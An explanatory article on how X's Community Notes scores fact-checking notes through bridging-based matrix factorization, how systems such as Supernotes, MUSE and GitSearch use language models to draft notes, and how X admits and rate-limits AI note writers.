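# Fact-checking notes drafted by language models and judged by human raters across viewpoints

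## How Community Notes decides which notes are shown

Community Notes is a fact-checking system on the social network X, formerly Twitter. Volunteers, called contributors, write short notes that add context to posts they consider misleading, and other contributors rate the notes. X shows a note to the public only if enough contributors with different points of view rate it helpful. Twitter started the system in January 2021 as a pilot named Birdwatch. By June 2026, about 1.4 million people had written or rated at least one note, and contributors had written about 2.75 million notes, according to updated figures from *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025). Meta, TikTok and YouTube have built similar systems.

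Since September 2025, X has also accepted notes from automated accounts that run on language models. These accounts may propose notes but may not rate them. Their notes, like those from volunteers, are shown only if people who usually disagree with each other find them helpful.

### From proposal to status

Suppose a post presents a ten-year-old photograph of a flood as yesterday's news, and a new contributor recognises the picture. She cannot write a note yet, because X makes newcomers rate other people's notes first. Her ratings have to agree often enough with the consensus that the crowd eventually reaches (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026, *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*). She can then write a note, usually one or two sentences on why the post may mislead, with links to supporting sources (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026, *Gaming Consensus*).

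Other contributors can now see the proposed note, but the general public cannot. Contributors choose which notes to rate. They mark each one Helpful, Somewhat Helpful or Not Helpful, and can tick a reason, such as argumentative language or incorrect information.

X's scoring program then gives the note one of three statuses: Helpful, Not Helpful or Needs More Ratings. Helpful notes appear under the post for everyone. Notes with the other two statuses stay hidden, and most notes remain at Needs More Ratings. Research papers abbreviate the statuses as CRH, CRNH and NMR, where the C stands for "currently". A note's status can change because new ratings can raise or lower its score. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that 30.2% of displayed notes later disappeared.

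*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025), a proposal by academics and members of X's team, describes the steps a language model can take over before a note is submitted: picking a post that needs a note, searching for evidence, reconciling conflicting sources, and writing the text. The proposal leaves rating to humans alone, on the grounds that people's trust in a note depends more on who evaluated it than on who drafted it. Human volunteers would also keep writing notes, and all notes would enter one pool under the same scoring rule.

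### The scoring model

Birdwatch at first worked by supermajority. A note became Helpful if at least 84% of its ratings were positive. Contributors tended to approve of notes from their own political side and reject notes from the other, so a large enough group on one side could carry a note alone. On 28 February 2022 Twitter replaced this rule with *bridging*, which means selecting items by support from people who usually disagree, not by the total number of votes. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, all of them Twitter employees at the time, published the method. For every rater $u$ and every note $n$, the model predicts a rating:

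$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u \cdot f_n$$

The actual ratings count 1 for Helpful, 0.5 for Somewhat Helpful and 0 for Not Helpful. The terms on the right are these:

- $\mu$ is the general tendency of all raters to mark notes helpful. In X's full data of June 2025 it came to 0.17, according to *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025).
- $i_u$, the rater's intercept, is that person's own generosity. Someone who marks nearly everything Helpful has a high one.
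- $f_u$ and $f_n$ are the rater factor and the note factor, which place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoint. If both have the same sign, their product raises the predicted rating; if the signs differ, it lowers it.
- $i_n$, the note's intercept, is the approval left over once generosity and viewpoint are accounted for. This is the helpfulness score, and it decides the note's status.

The program's only input is the record of who rated which note and how, with no information about raters' politics. It fits the numbers for all raters and notes at once, so that the predicted ratings are as close as possible to the actual ones. People who have rated alike get similar factors. On X, the rater factor closely tracks left and right, but Bertani and colleagues caution that it is only a pattern in rating behaviour and may include disagreements unrelated to party. Wojcik and colleagues tried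 adding a second factor but decided against it because it reduced the prediction error on ratings held back for testing only from 0.076 to 0.073.

In the basic model a note becomes Helpful at a score of 0.40 or more and Not Helpful at −0.08 or less. Anything in between needs more ratings.

A small invented example makes the arithmetic visible. Let $\mu$ be 0.2, let every rater's intercept be 0, and let every rater have a factor of either +1 or −1. Ten people rate note P. The eight "+" raters all mark it Helpful and the two "−" raters both mark it Not Helpful, so its average rating is 0.8. The model has to match a rating of 1 on one side and 0 on the other:

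$$0.2 + i_n + f_n = 1$$
$$0.2 + i_n - f_n = 0$$

Adding the two equations cancels $f_n$ and leaves $0.4 + 2i_n = 1$, so P's score $i_n$ is 0.3. Its note factor $f_n$ is 0.5, which is well on the "+" side.

Note Q also has ten raters, five on each side. On each side four mark it Helpful and one marks it Not Helpful, so both sides average 0.8. The closest prediction for a group of raters with identical factors is the group's average, which gives:

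$$0.2 + i_n + f_n = 0.8$$
$$0.2 + i_n - f_n = 0.8$$

Here $f_n$ is 0 and the score is 0.6. P and Q have the same average rating, but only Q passes 0.40.

If ninety more "+" raters marked P Helpful, its average would rise to 0.98, but its score would stay at 0.3 because the extra support comes from the same side. The old 84% rule would then have shown P but not Q, which had 80% positive ratings.

The rule change seems to have altered raters' behavior as well as the results. Bertani and colleagues compared the eight months before the change with the seven months after. Contributors split less cleanly into two opposing camps after the change, even among those active in both periods. However, the share of negative relationships between raters and note authors rose from 32% to 39%. The comparison is observational and the system was growing at the time, so the new rule may not be the whole cause.

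### Why thinly rated notes score low

The example left out a penalty on the size of the estimates. The program actually minimises the squared gaps between predicted and actual ratings, plus 0.15 times the square of each intercept and 0.03 times the square of each factor. This penalty, called regularisation, keeps an estimate near zero until there is enough data to move it. Wojcik and colleagues had good reason to use it, because the median note in their pilot data had four ratings.

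The formula that Wojcik and colleagues published adds up the squared gaps between predicted and actual ratings, but it applies the penalty on a note's score only once, so the penalty does not grow with the number of ratings. This has the same effect as adding a small, fixed number of imaginary raters whose ratings each imply a score of zero. They pull the score strongly toward zero when a note has four real raters, but hardly at all when it has a hundred.

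Put an invented number on it. Say the penalty is worth five imaginary raters, and take a note that every real rater on both sides marks Helpful. Without a penalty its score would be 0.8, which is the rating of 1 minus the $\mu$ of 0.2. With the penalty, $n$ real ratings give a score of

$$0.8 \times \frac{n}{n+5}$$

The note's score is 0.36 after four ratings, 0.53 after ten and 0.76 after a hundred. Four ratings are too few to get the note displayed, even when all four are favorable, because the score is still below the threshold of 0.40. Note Q, which has ten ratings, would drop from 0.6 to 0.40, exactly at the threshold.

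The penalty on intercepts is also five times the penalty on factors, which settles a case the formula alone leaves open. Suppose a note has ratings only from "+" raters, all of whom mark it Helpful. Their ratings fix the sum of $i_n$ and $f_n$ at 0.8 but don't determine how to divide it. The total penalty is smallest when the factor $f_n$ is five times the score $i_n$, so the score is about 0.13. Approval from one side therefore counts mostly as a sign of viewpoint until someone on the other side also marks the note Helpful. Wojcik and colleagues chose the heavier penalty on intercepts because they thought it worse to display a poor note than to miss a good one.

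In 2022 the program also ignored notes with fewer than five ratings and raters who had rated fewer than ten notes. It scored the notes once, dropped raters whose early ratings had matched the provisional outcome less than 66% of the time and contributors whose own notes had done badly, and then scored everything again without them. X has since added other steps, including a search for groups that coordinate their ratings and a waiting period in which a newly Helpful note gathers more ratings. In practice, a note now needs about 10 ratings to be marked Helpful and 5 to be marked Not Helpful, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) by Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who run the system at X.

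### What a displayed note does

Before Twitter adopted the scoring rule, Wojcik and colleagues tested it in a December 2021 survey of 7,387 Twitter users who were not contributors. Some saw a misleading post alone, and others saw the same post with a note. Notes that the old supermajority rule would have picked made people 22% less likely to agree with the post's claim, compared with 41% for notes picked by the new model. Democrats found the new model's picks about three percentage points more helpful than the alternatives, and Republicans about ten points more. The survey used only 38 notes, and the people running it had built the product, so the exact effect sizes deserve some caution, but their direction is what one would expect from a rule that stops one side from getting a note shown without support from the other.

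On the platform, notes slow the spread of the posts they correct. Miller and colleagues cite one measurement in which reposts dropped by 46% after a note appeared, and another in which notes cut the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average and the odds that the author deleted the post roughly doubled.

These gains depend heavily on timing. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (Arora, Aouidef and Goel, 2026) cites earlier research showing that a note becomes public a median of 18.1 hours after the post is created, while a post gets half of its reposts in 6.25 hours on average. A typical note appears after most of the sharing is over, so cutting reposts by half from then on prevents far fewer than doing so from the first hour.

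### Too few notes, and too few ratings

Most proposed notes never reach the public. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues found that 9.4% of the notes contributors wrote between January 2024 and June 2026 had the status Helpful, while 87.1% had the status Needs More Ratings. The Helpful share has broadly declined since May 2024.

Readers encounter notes on posts, so the share of posts that display a note matters more to them than the share of notes displayed. In the 2024 data, 9% of posts with at least one proposed note displayed one. Two papers from late 2026 report somewhat higher shares, though neither gives a current figure for all of X. Bertani and colleagues, using earlier data, found a share of about 13%. *Fact-check?* (2026) examined posts that users had asked Grok, X's chatbot, about. Of the 4,565 that had proposed notes, 968 (21%) displayed one. That share is probably higher than the share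 across X, because people tend to ask about posts that are already drawing attention, which also attracts raters.

Some of the missing notes could never have been shown, because X's code hides every note arguing that a post is accurate. Such notes made up 27% of the Grok sample. The raw percentages therefore overstate the shortage of displayed notes a little, but it is still large.

One cause is a shortage of writers. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues found that about 40,000 people write at least one note in a given month, out of roughly 605,000 who write or rate. Since 2024, the most prolific 1% of authors have written 36% of all Helpful notes. Newcomers are also leaving sooner. Of those who wrote their first note in the second half of 2023, 40% were still writing a year later, compared with 31% of those who started in the second half of 2024. Researching a claim and finding a source that will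 convince a sceptic takes time, and the writers are unpaid. Machine drafting is meant to make up for this shortage. Li and colleagues expected its main benefits to be speed and volume, including notes on obscure claims that no volunteer would get round to.

The other cause is a shortage of ratings, which more drafts can make worse. Miller and colleagues report that in June 2026, 54% of the notes still waiting for a decision had fewer than 10 ratings, so they had effectively no chance of becoming Helpful, however good they were. Others had plenty of ratings but no agreement, as usually happens with notes on bitterly disputed posts. Between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, the number of submitted notes grew by a factor of 1.59, while the total number of ratings hardly changed. Arora and colleagues calculate that ratings per note fell by 35%. When the same number of ratings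 is spread over more notes, the penalty on notes with few ratings has a larger effect, and a good draft can fail because too few people looked at it. An AI writer increases the number of notes the public sees only if its drafts win agreement with fewer ratings than the notes they compete with.

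## Drafting notes to suit a predicted jury of raters

If a program can estimate how contributors would rate a draft, its operator can reduce the number of ratings needed by discarding weak drafts before anyone on X has to read them. De, Bakker and colleagues (2025), in *Supernotes*, built a system on this idea. They posted the paper in 2024, before X admitted automated accounts, and one of them, Jay Baxter, works on Community Notes at X. The language models they used are now outdated, but the design would work with any model.

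A Supernote is a note that a language model writes by combining several existing notes on the same post. According to De and colleagues, a useful note may stay at Needs More Ratings because only one political side accepts its tone or because it contains only part of the context. Their example is a post announcing that President Biden would cancel medical debt for millions of Americans if he won re-election. One of the three notes waiting under it pointed out that a president has no authority to cancel debt and linked to an article on the Supreme Court's student loan ruling. Another opened with "He's not going to do it" and cited Commonsense.com. The third reported that the administration planned to ban medical debt from credit reports. The Supernote combined the court ruling with the credit-report plan, kept both links and left out the jeer, so Biden's critics and supporters could each find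 something in it to accept.

### A hundred drafts and a simulated jury

For each post, De and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, write 100 drafts. To vary the drafts, they gave it the post with a different selection of the existing notes in a different order each time, and used a high randomness setting. They used only notes that called the post misleading and still had the status Needs More Ratings, and they included each note's ratings and reason tags. They instructed the model to write a text of at most 280 characters that could replace all the existing notes, would maximise agreement among raters of different opinions and added no new facts.

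The researchers used a simulated jury to predict which of the 100 drafts raters would like best. They sampled contributors at random from everyone who had rated notes on X and predicted how each of them would rate each draft. The jurors are real people, but they never see the drafts. The idea came partly from an earlier system for writing political consensus statements.

The predictor takes 1,026 numbers as input. An OpenAI embedding model, which turns texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers, produces 512 of them from the post's text and 512 from the note's. The other two are the juror's rater factor and rater intercept from X's scoring model. The predictor outputs three probabilities, one each for Helpful, Somewhat Helpful and Not Helpful.

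The calculation therefore represents each juror by only two numbers, one for viewpoint and one for generosity. Two jurors with the same numbers get identical predictions, even if one is a doctor and the note is about vaccines.

De and colleagues built the predictor from 2.1 million public ratings of English-language notes, leaving out everything from before 2023. They trained it on the oldest 80% of the data, tuned the settings on the next 10% and tested it on the newest 10%, so the test resembled real use, where a draft is always newer than the training data. A ten-layer neural network reached an AUC of 0.85, while simpler models scored between 0.71 and 0.78. AUC measures how well a model ranks cases, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

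### Why the likeliest rating is the wrong one to use

The scoring model takes ratings as input, but the predictor outputs probabilities. Converting these by assigning each juror their most probable rating inflates the scores.

In a hypothetical case, $\mu$ is 0.2, every juror's intercept is 0, and both political sides react alike to each of two drafts. Every juror has a 55% chance of rating draft A Helpful and a 45% chance of rating it Not Helpful. For draft B, the chances are 95% and 5%. Helpful is every juror's most likely rating for both drafts, so both get a unanimous jury and a score of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. Draft A would easily pass X's threshold of 0.40, though almost half of real raters would reject it. The method also gives A and B the same score, which is a serious fault in a tool for choosing the best of 100 drafts.

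De and colleagues instead sampled each juror's rating from the predicted probabilities. In a large jury, about 55% of jurors then mark draft A Helpful, giving it a score of 0.55 − 0.2 = 0.35. Draft B scores 0.75, so it ranks higher and passes, while A fails.

The simpler method tends to predict scores that are too high because Helpful is the most common rating on X. In X's data of June 2025, 59.6% of ratings were Helpful, 37.4% Not Helpful and 3.0% Somewhat Helpful, according to *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*. The method will therefore usually count an uncertain juror as rating a note Helpful. When De and colleagues always took the most likely rating, predicted scores clustered at a ceiling of about 0.6, the score a unanimous jury yields with real raters' numbers. The average gap between predicted and actual scores was 0.16. Drawing ratings in proportion to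 their predicted probabilities reduced it to 0.09.

This only works if the probabilities are calibrated, so that jurors with a predicted 70% chance of choosing Helpful choose it about 70% of the time. De and colleagues compared predictions with observed ratings for all three categories and found no systematic over- or underconfidence.

### Turning the jury's ratings into a score

The last calculation uses X's scoring formula, but with most of it already filled in. The general tendency $\mu$ and each juror's intercept $i_u$ and factor $f_u$ are known from past ratings. Only the draft's helpfulness score $i_n$ and its note factor $f_n$ are missing. Least squares finds the pair that minimises

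$$\sum_u \left( r_u - \mu - i_u - i_n - f_u f_n \right)^2$$

where $r_u$ is the rating drawn for juror $u$.

This amounts to fitting a straight line, with each juror's factor on the horizontal axis and the juror's rating minus $\mu$ and $i_u$ on the vertical axis. The slope of the best line is the note factor. Its height at zero is the helpfulness score, so the score is the approval that the line predicts from someone in the middle of the viewpoint scale.

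A lopsided jury does little harm for the same reason. Extra jurors who react like the others on their side don't move the line, just as ninety more ratings from one side didn't change note P's score in the earlier example.

A simulated jury can also be as large as its operator likes, so the predicted score is best read as an estimate of what a draft would earn with many ratings, more than most notes on X ever get.

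De and colleagues also removed drafts that a language model judged to be speculative, opinionated or not neutral in tone. Simple checks rejected drafts with invalid links, with links that appeared in none of the human notes, or with more than 280 characters, not counting links. Invalid links were the most common problem, found in 8% of drafts, compared with 22% of those written by the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. The highest-scoring draft that passed became the Supernote.

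None of these checks tests whether a draft is true. The system relies on the volunteers' notes for its facts, and De and colleagues left it to future work to verify that the sources support the claims.

Before involving any participants, the researchers tested how well the jury could rank notes that humans had written. In a sample of 2,000 notes from the test data, the note with the highest predicted score on a post also had the highest actual score for 70% of posts, about twice the rate of random guessing. The figure was 76% for posts with two notes, 73% for posts with three and 49% for posts with more. Ranking 100 drafts is probably harder still, because drafts from one model working on the same material resemble each other more than notes by different volunteers do.

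### The experiment with human raters

For the main experiment, De and colleagues recruited 42 adults in the United States through an online platform. Half described themselves as left-leaning and half as right-leaning. Each participant saw 12 posts from a pool of 100. Every post came with the Supernote and the best existing human note, unlabelled and in random order. The best human note was the one with the highest helpfulness score one hour after the post had received its third note. Participants rated both notes on X's three-point scale and then chose the more helpful one. This produced 1,008 ratings, about five per note.

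Participants preferred the Supernote 75.2% of the time, and 68.9% of the time when they had rated both notes Helpful. On X's rating scale from 0 to 1, Supernotes averaged 0.76 and the best human notes 0.58. Participants also rated Supernotes higher on sources, clarity, coverage, context and neutrality. The differences were largest on context and sources, as one would expect, since merging two notes adds facts and links.

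A high average can still come mostly from one side, so De and colleagues also computed helpfulness scores with X's method. To place each participant on X's viewpoint scale, they estimated a rater factor from the participant's ratings of ten extra notes about US politics that divide raters on X. The Supernotes' mean helpfulness score was 0.32, compared with 0.24 for the best human notes.

Both means are below 0.40, the score at which X displays a note. But X's scoring model pulls notes with few ratings toward zero, and these notes had only five each. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) shows the same effect with notes on X, where recomputing scores from a subset of the ratings lowered them for both human and machine notes. It would therefore be too harsh to conclude from the means that the average Supernote is not good enough to appear. The gap between the average Supernote's 0.32 and its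 rivals' 0.24 is more informative than either number alone.

However, errors in the predictor may explain some of the shortfall. Every Supernote in the experiment had a predicted score above 0.40. Choosing the draft with the highest predicted score out of 100 tends to select one whose score is an overestimate. The predictor's average error on human notes is 0.09, which is large enough for this to matter. Generating more drafts per post would increase the overestimation unless the predictor also improved.

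### What choosing the draft adds

The 75.2% could reflect the language model's skill at merging notes, the simulated jury's skill at picking a good draft, or both. To isolate the jury's contribution, De and colleagues showed 20 new participants 40 of the posts, each with the Supernote and a randomly chosen draft from the same batch of 100. Participants preferred the Supernote 61.5% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 66%).

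The same model wrote both texts from the same pool of notes, so the difference comes from selection. The selection is partly a choice of which human notes to use, because the drafts drew on different subsets. When both drafts used the same notes, the Supernote won 59.1% of the time, but the interval starts at 50%, so this is weak evidence that the jury can pick the better wording of the same facts.

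Two win rates give a rough estimate of how much selection among drafts contributed to the main result. The Supernote beat the best human note 75.2% of the time, or at odds of about 3 to 1, and a random draft 61.5% of the time, or at odds of 1.6 to 1. If such odds multiply, as they do in the usual rating systems for chess players, a random draft would beat the best human note at odds of about 1.9 to 1, or 65% of the time. This is only an estimate, because the two experiments had different participants and only partly the same posts. Still, merging the notes seems to have accounted for most of the improvement, with a smaller but useful gain from choosing among the drafts.

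The random drafts in the ablation had passed neither the jury nor the rule checks, so the 61.5% reflects the effect of the whole selection stage. De and colleagues also did not compare the Supernote with the draft that had the highest average predicted rating across all raters, regardless of viewpoint. That comparison matters most for bridging, because without it we can't tell whether predicting agreement across political sides works better than predicting popularity.

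### Which posts and which raters

De and colleagues filtered posts with stalled notes to get their sample of 100. They kept a post only if their own model scored the Supernote above 0.40 and higher than the best human note. They also dropped posts on which a human note had already reached Helpful status, along with posts that were long, contained video or were not in English. A working system would apply a similar filter, because there is no reason to submit a draft that is likely to fail. The filter is therefore fair for testing how the system would perform in deployment. But the 75.2% applies only to posts where the model had predicted that the Supernote would do well, and it can't be used to estimate how many of X's unnoted posts could get a successful Supernote.

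The participants also differed from X's contributors. They were paid, worked outside the platform and had to rate whatever appeared on the screen, whereas contributors on X choose what to rate and leave many notes unrated. The experiment shows that people tend to like a Supernote when they are made to read it, but not whether enough contributors would choose to read it.

Another weakness is that neither the drafting model nor the predictor used images, although 59% of the posts in the experiment had one. The human notes sometimes make up for this by describing what a picture shows, but a simulated juror's reaction to a note about a doctored photograph is still based only on text.

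The most serious limit of Supernotes is that the system merges notes volunteers have already written, so it can't help with a post that has none. In the experiment, the process started an hour after a post's third note. By then many posts have already done most of their spreading, and plenty never get three notes. *GITSEARCH* (Singh, Jaidka and colleagues, 2026) collected 78,698 tweets about US politics that had at least one note, and only 51% of them had more than one.

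### Systems that look for new evidence

A system that searches the web can start drafting as soon as a post appears. *Customized large language models can outperform Community Notes in correcting misinformation* (Zhou, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) describes an early one, MUSE, built around OpenAI's GPT-4. GPT-4 turns a post into several search queries, and MUSE discards pages of low relevance. It ranks the rest by publisher, using a media-rating organisation's scores for factual accuracy and bias, and reads the most reliable first, stopping once two pages refute the claim or the credible pages run out. Other software extracts text from images and identifies public figures. GPT-4 then writes the correction from the evidence and cites the pages.

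Ten fact-checking experts rated the notes without knowing who or what had written them. MUSE averaged 8.1 out of 10, human notes with high helpfulness scores 6.3, and GPT-4 without search or image tools 5.9. Hindsight can't explain MUSE's higher score, because for this comparison MUSE could use only pages published before the post, while the human notes came an average of 14 hours after it.

Ordinary readers were less impressed than the experts. Zhou and colleagues also showed posts and corrections to 988 Americans. MUSE's corrections raised belief that a post was misleading from 4.5 to 4.9 on a seven-point scale, and no other kind of correction had a significant effect. But participants found MUSE about as trustworthy as the highly rated human notes, and no correction changed their willingness to share the post. X's threshold depends on what raters think, so a note that experts prefer for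 its thoroughness may be little more likely to meet it.

Search also prevents most dead or irrelevant references, which better models still produce without it. About half of the links that GPT-4 supplied without search were dead. In a 2026 revision of the paper, Zhou and colleagues repeated the check with GPT-5.5, again without search. By their automated measure, 43% of its references were dead or irrelevant, compared with 2% for MUSE.

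GitSearch, the system that Singh and colleagues built, goes a step further by deciding what to search for. It works in three stages:

1. A language model reads the post and any waiting human notes and lists what is missing. It sorts each gap into one of six types, such as a contradiction between notes or a vague reference, rates its severity from 1 to 5 and suggests a search query.
2. A model with web access looks for evidence on the most serious gaps and writes a short fact-checking article.
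3. A model without web access condenses the article into a note. It may use only claims and links from the article.

One tweet in the test data accused Democrats of voting to make the government publish child abuse material, but did not name the law. The five waiting notes disagreed with each other. GitSearch listed the unnamed law as a gap, identified it as the Epstein Files Transparency Act, and found the clause that forbids releasing such material. Merging the five notes would have meant choosing between them without new evidence.

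Singh and colleagues tested GitSearch on 488 tweets from May to September 2025, all of which had a Helpful human note. GitSearch wrote a note for 99% of them. A system that merges waiting notes could work on only 54%, because the other tweets had none. Both percentages count notes regardless of quality.

For quality, two evaluators who knew US politics each took 50 tweets and compared four notes per tweet. All three automated systems ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The results were as follows:

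| Source of the note | Mean helpfulness (1 to 5) | How often evaluators preferred GitSearch to it |
|---|---|---|
| GitSearch | 3.87 | – |
| Plain web search | 3.44 | 59% |
| Helpful human note | 3.36 | 69% |
| Merged waiting notes | 3.14 | 81% |

Plain web search used the same model and, like GitSearch, a single search call, so its lower score suggests that listing the gaps first helps. But GitSearch also makes two model calls without search, one to list the gaps and one to condense the article, and some of its advantage may come from that extra work. GitSearch's advantage over the human notes came mainly from context. The evaluators judged that 87% of its notes included all the necessary context, compared with 69% of the human ones. Its notes were also longer, but the advantage remained when Singh and colleagues controlled for length.

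The 81% comes from a comparison with a merging system that Singh and colleagues call Supernotes-Lite. It has no simulated jury and writes a single summary, whereas the full Supernotes system would choose among 100. The comparison shows that fresh evidence beats plain merging, but not whether it would beat merging with selection.

The human evaluation also left out tweets without waiting notes, which are the main reason for wanting a system like GitSearch. Each of the 100 tweets came with a merged note, so each must have had a waiting human note to merge. For tweets without one, the evidence comes from an automated judge, GPT-5.2, whose helpfulness ratings agreed only moderately with the evaluators'. It rated GitSearch just 0.16 points above plain web search on its five-point scale, a difference small enough to be chance. GitSearch scored 0.23 points higher on tweets that did have waiting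 notes, so even a system that can search seems to benefit from knowing what volunteers have already argued about.

Hindsight is a bigger worry here than for MUSE. The volunteers wrote their notes while the news was fresh, whereas GitSearch searched the web later, after journalists had had time to establish the facts. The automated judge scored GitSearch's notes on tweets from May, the oldest in the set, at 3.51 for helpfulness, and its notes on tweets from June to August between 2.98 and 3.16. Singh and colleagues accept that the system may be less reliable on breaking news. The two evaluators also rated separate tweets, so their ratings can't show whether people who usually disagree would both approve of the same note.

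### Combining search with prediction

The two designs solve different problems. Searching supplies facts that no volunteer has yet found, and a simulated jury estimates which wording of those facts will win agreement. A system could do both by searching for evidence, writing several drafts from it and submitting the one with the best predicted score.

A system can also collect feedback instead of predicting it. In February 2026 X introduced Collaborative Notes, which its Grok model drafts and revises in response to contributors' ratings and written suggestions. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, analysed 19,146 versions of such notes. The suggestions improved the drafts, but only 1.8% of the notes reached Helpful status, compared with 14.1% of other AI-written notes and 9.0% of human ones. Half of the collaborative notes had five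 raters or fewer across all versions, and fewer than half of the people who rated a first version also rated the second. Collecting feedback on drafts uses up ratings that the finished note needs. De, Slaughter and colleagues suggest that predictive models like the one behind Supernotes could help decide which suggestions to adopt.

Miller and colleagues point out that researchers had tested Supernotes and similar fact-checking systems only outside production, with recruited participants or hired experts. X's own note writer uses a simpler version of the selection step in production. It researches a post and samples up to three drafts from each of two Grok models. A model then predicts from the text whether raters will find each draft helpful, and the writer keeps the highest-scoring draft from each Grok model. The system does not simulate individual jurors, and human raters judge the drafts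 it selects.

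## How X admits AI note writers and limits their output

A single operator with a language model can produce hundreds of plausible notes a day, and each would compete for the same scarce ratings. X therefore makes operators pass a test before raters see any of their notes. After that, it sets each writer a daily limit based on how raters judged the writer's earlier notes.

### The first year

X announced AI note writers on 1 July 2025 with the slogan "AI helping humans. Humans still in charge", in a post that The Week (2025) reproduced. Developers could start immediately, but only in a test mode that kept their notes out of public view. X planned to admit the first writers by the end of that month, according to MediaPost's *AI Chatbots To Begin Writing 'Community Notes' On X*. Miller and colleagues report that it admitted the first one on 2 September.

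By early November, eight AI accounts were writing 5% to 10% of the notes that became public each day, according to CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025). One of them, Zesty Walnut Grackle (X gives contributors random bird names), was already the most prolific contributor, human or AI. In *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes on X*, Mantzarlis (2025) counted 1,143 notes from this account since 1 September, 174 of which were rated Helpful.

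R Street, an American think tank, reported in *AI Writers on Community Notes* that 27 AI accounts had enrolled by March 2026. The publication Indicator found that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May. According to DiResta (2026) in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, X itself runs the six AI writers that dominate the system.

Miller and colleagues report that the number of notes reaching Helpful status each day rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. If AI writers still wrote about half of these notes at the end of that period, the number written by humans had hardly fallen, and most of the AI notes added to the total rather than replacing human notes.

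### What an AI writer may do

An operator needs an X account with a verified phone number and email address that does not already belong to a contributor. X doesn't see how the writer works, so operators can use any model and any method. The writer connects to X through an API, a set of commands that one program can send to another. Miller and colleagues list five things it can do:

- fetch posts that may need a note;
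- have X's software score a draft;
- submit a note;
- delete a note it has submitted;
- look up the status and ratings of its own notes.

An AI note writer cannot rate notes, as Analytics India Magazine reported when the programme began. It can submit only one note per post, and the note must include a link and fit in 280 characters, according to X's quick-start guide for developers. The API accepts notes arguing that a post is accurate, but X's code never displays them.

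Once an AI writer has at least 100 more Helpful than Not Helpful notes from the last 90 days, X shows it the ratings on its notes as they come in. X groups these ratings by the raters' viewpoint into positive, neutral and negative rater factors. The operator can therefore see early whether only one side approves of a note, and delete it if so.

Purple text on the rating form and on the note's detail page shows raters that a note is AI-generated. X's public data also marks AI writers' accounts with their own enrolment code. But the label covers only notes submitted through the API. CJR mentions a bot operating outside the API, Hilarious Ridge Hoopoe, that wrote more than 50,000 notes in a year to warn users about deceptive sites.

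### The entry test

AI accounts can't qualify by rating, as human newcomers do, so they qualify by writing notes in test mode. X had not published the criteria when R Street's study appeared, but Miller and colleagues have since given the exact thresholds. X applies three checks to a writer's 50 most recent notes:

1. At least 95% must have working links, which means 48 of the 50.
2. At least 98% must pass a classifier that looks for harassment and abuse, so only one note may fail.
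3. The notes must score well enough on a model called ClaimOpinion.

ClaimOpinion predicts whether raters will find a note helpful, based on whether it addresses the post's claims and avoids opinion. X built it by training DistilRoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, on the statuses of past notes and the reasons raters selected. To pass, a writer must have at least 15 of the 50 notes score above the 20th percentile of notes that became Helpful, and no more than 15 score below the 5th percentile.

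This standard is low. If a writer's notes scored like ordinary Helpful notes, about 40 of the 50 would clear the higher line and two or three would fall below the lower one. Operators can also score drafts in advance and discard weak ones before they count toward the test. X's developer documentation page *Evaluate Community Notes* describes a command that takes a draft's text and the post's ID and returns the ClaimOpinion score.

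By June 2026, 65 accounts had started the test, but 13 of them never submitted the required 50 notes. Of the 52 that finished, 47 passed and 5 failed on ClaimOpinion. Of the 47 that passed, 32 went on to submit notes for rating, and 19 of those were still active. There are fewer operators than accounts because X runs several accounts itself.

None of the three checks shows whether a note is true. A working link may lead to a page that doesn't support the note, and ClaimOpinion cannot look anything up. CJR found an AI note that placed an incident on 9 September 2025, "after Trump's presidency ended in January 2021". Raters rejected it, but a note can contain an error like this and still be neutral, relevant and linked to a live page.

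### The daily quota

After the entry test, a writer's limit depends mainly on its hit rate. This is the number of Helpful notes minus the number of Not Helpful notes, divided by all the notes counted. A writer with 18 Helpful notes, 6 Not Helpful and 76 undecided has a hit rate of 12%.

X calculates the rate over the writer's last 100 notes and again over the last 14 days, and uses the higher figure. The 14-day version leaves out undecided notes with fewer than 10 ratings, so that writers don't suffer for taking on posts that few raters see. For a hit rate $h$ of at least 5%, Miller and colleagues give the daily limit $L$ as

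$$L = \begin{cases} 15 + 700\,(h - 0.05) & \text{if } 0.05 \le h < 0.10 \\ 50 + 3000\,(h - 0.10) & \text{if } 0.10 \le h < 0.15 \\ 200 + 6000\,(h - 0.15) & \text{if } 0.15 \le h < 0.20 \\ 500 & \text{if } h \ge 0.20 \end{cases}$$

A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day. At 12% the limit is 50 + 3000 × 0.02 = 110, at 18% it is 200 + 6000 × 0.03 = 380, and from 20% it stays at 500. Below 5%, the limit is 300 times the hit rate. In that range, X uses the rate over the last 20 notes if it is higher, so a struggling writer can raise its limit by improving its recent notes.

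A second rule prevents sudden growth by capping a writer's daily submissions at five times its average daily output over the last 30 days, though this cap never falls below 5. A writer that has averaged 10 notes a day can submit at most 50 a day, even with a hit rate of 20%. New writers start at 10 a day until they have submitted 20 notes. If X takes the average over all 30 days, a new writer that kept a hit rate of 20% and used its full allowance every day would need about five weeks to reach 500 notes a day.

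X also quickly lowers a writer's daily limit when raters reject too many of its recent notes. It counts only notes that have reached a verdict of Helpful or Not Helpful. If at least three of the last five were Not Helpful, the limit drops to 5 notes a day, whatever the hit rate. If at least eight of the last ten were Not Helpful, it drops to 2.

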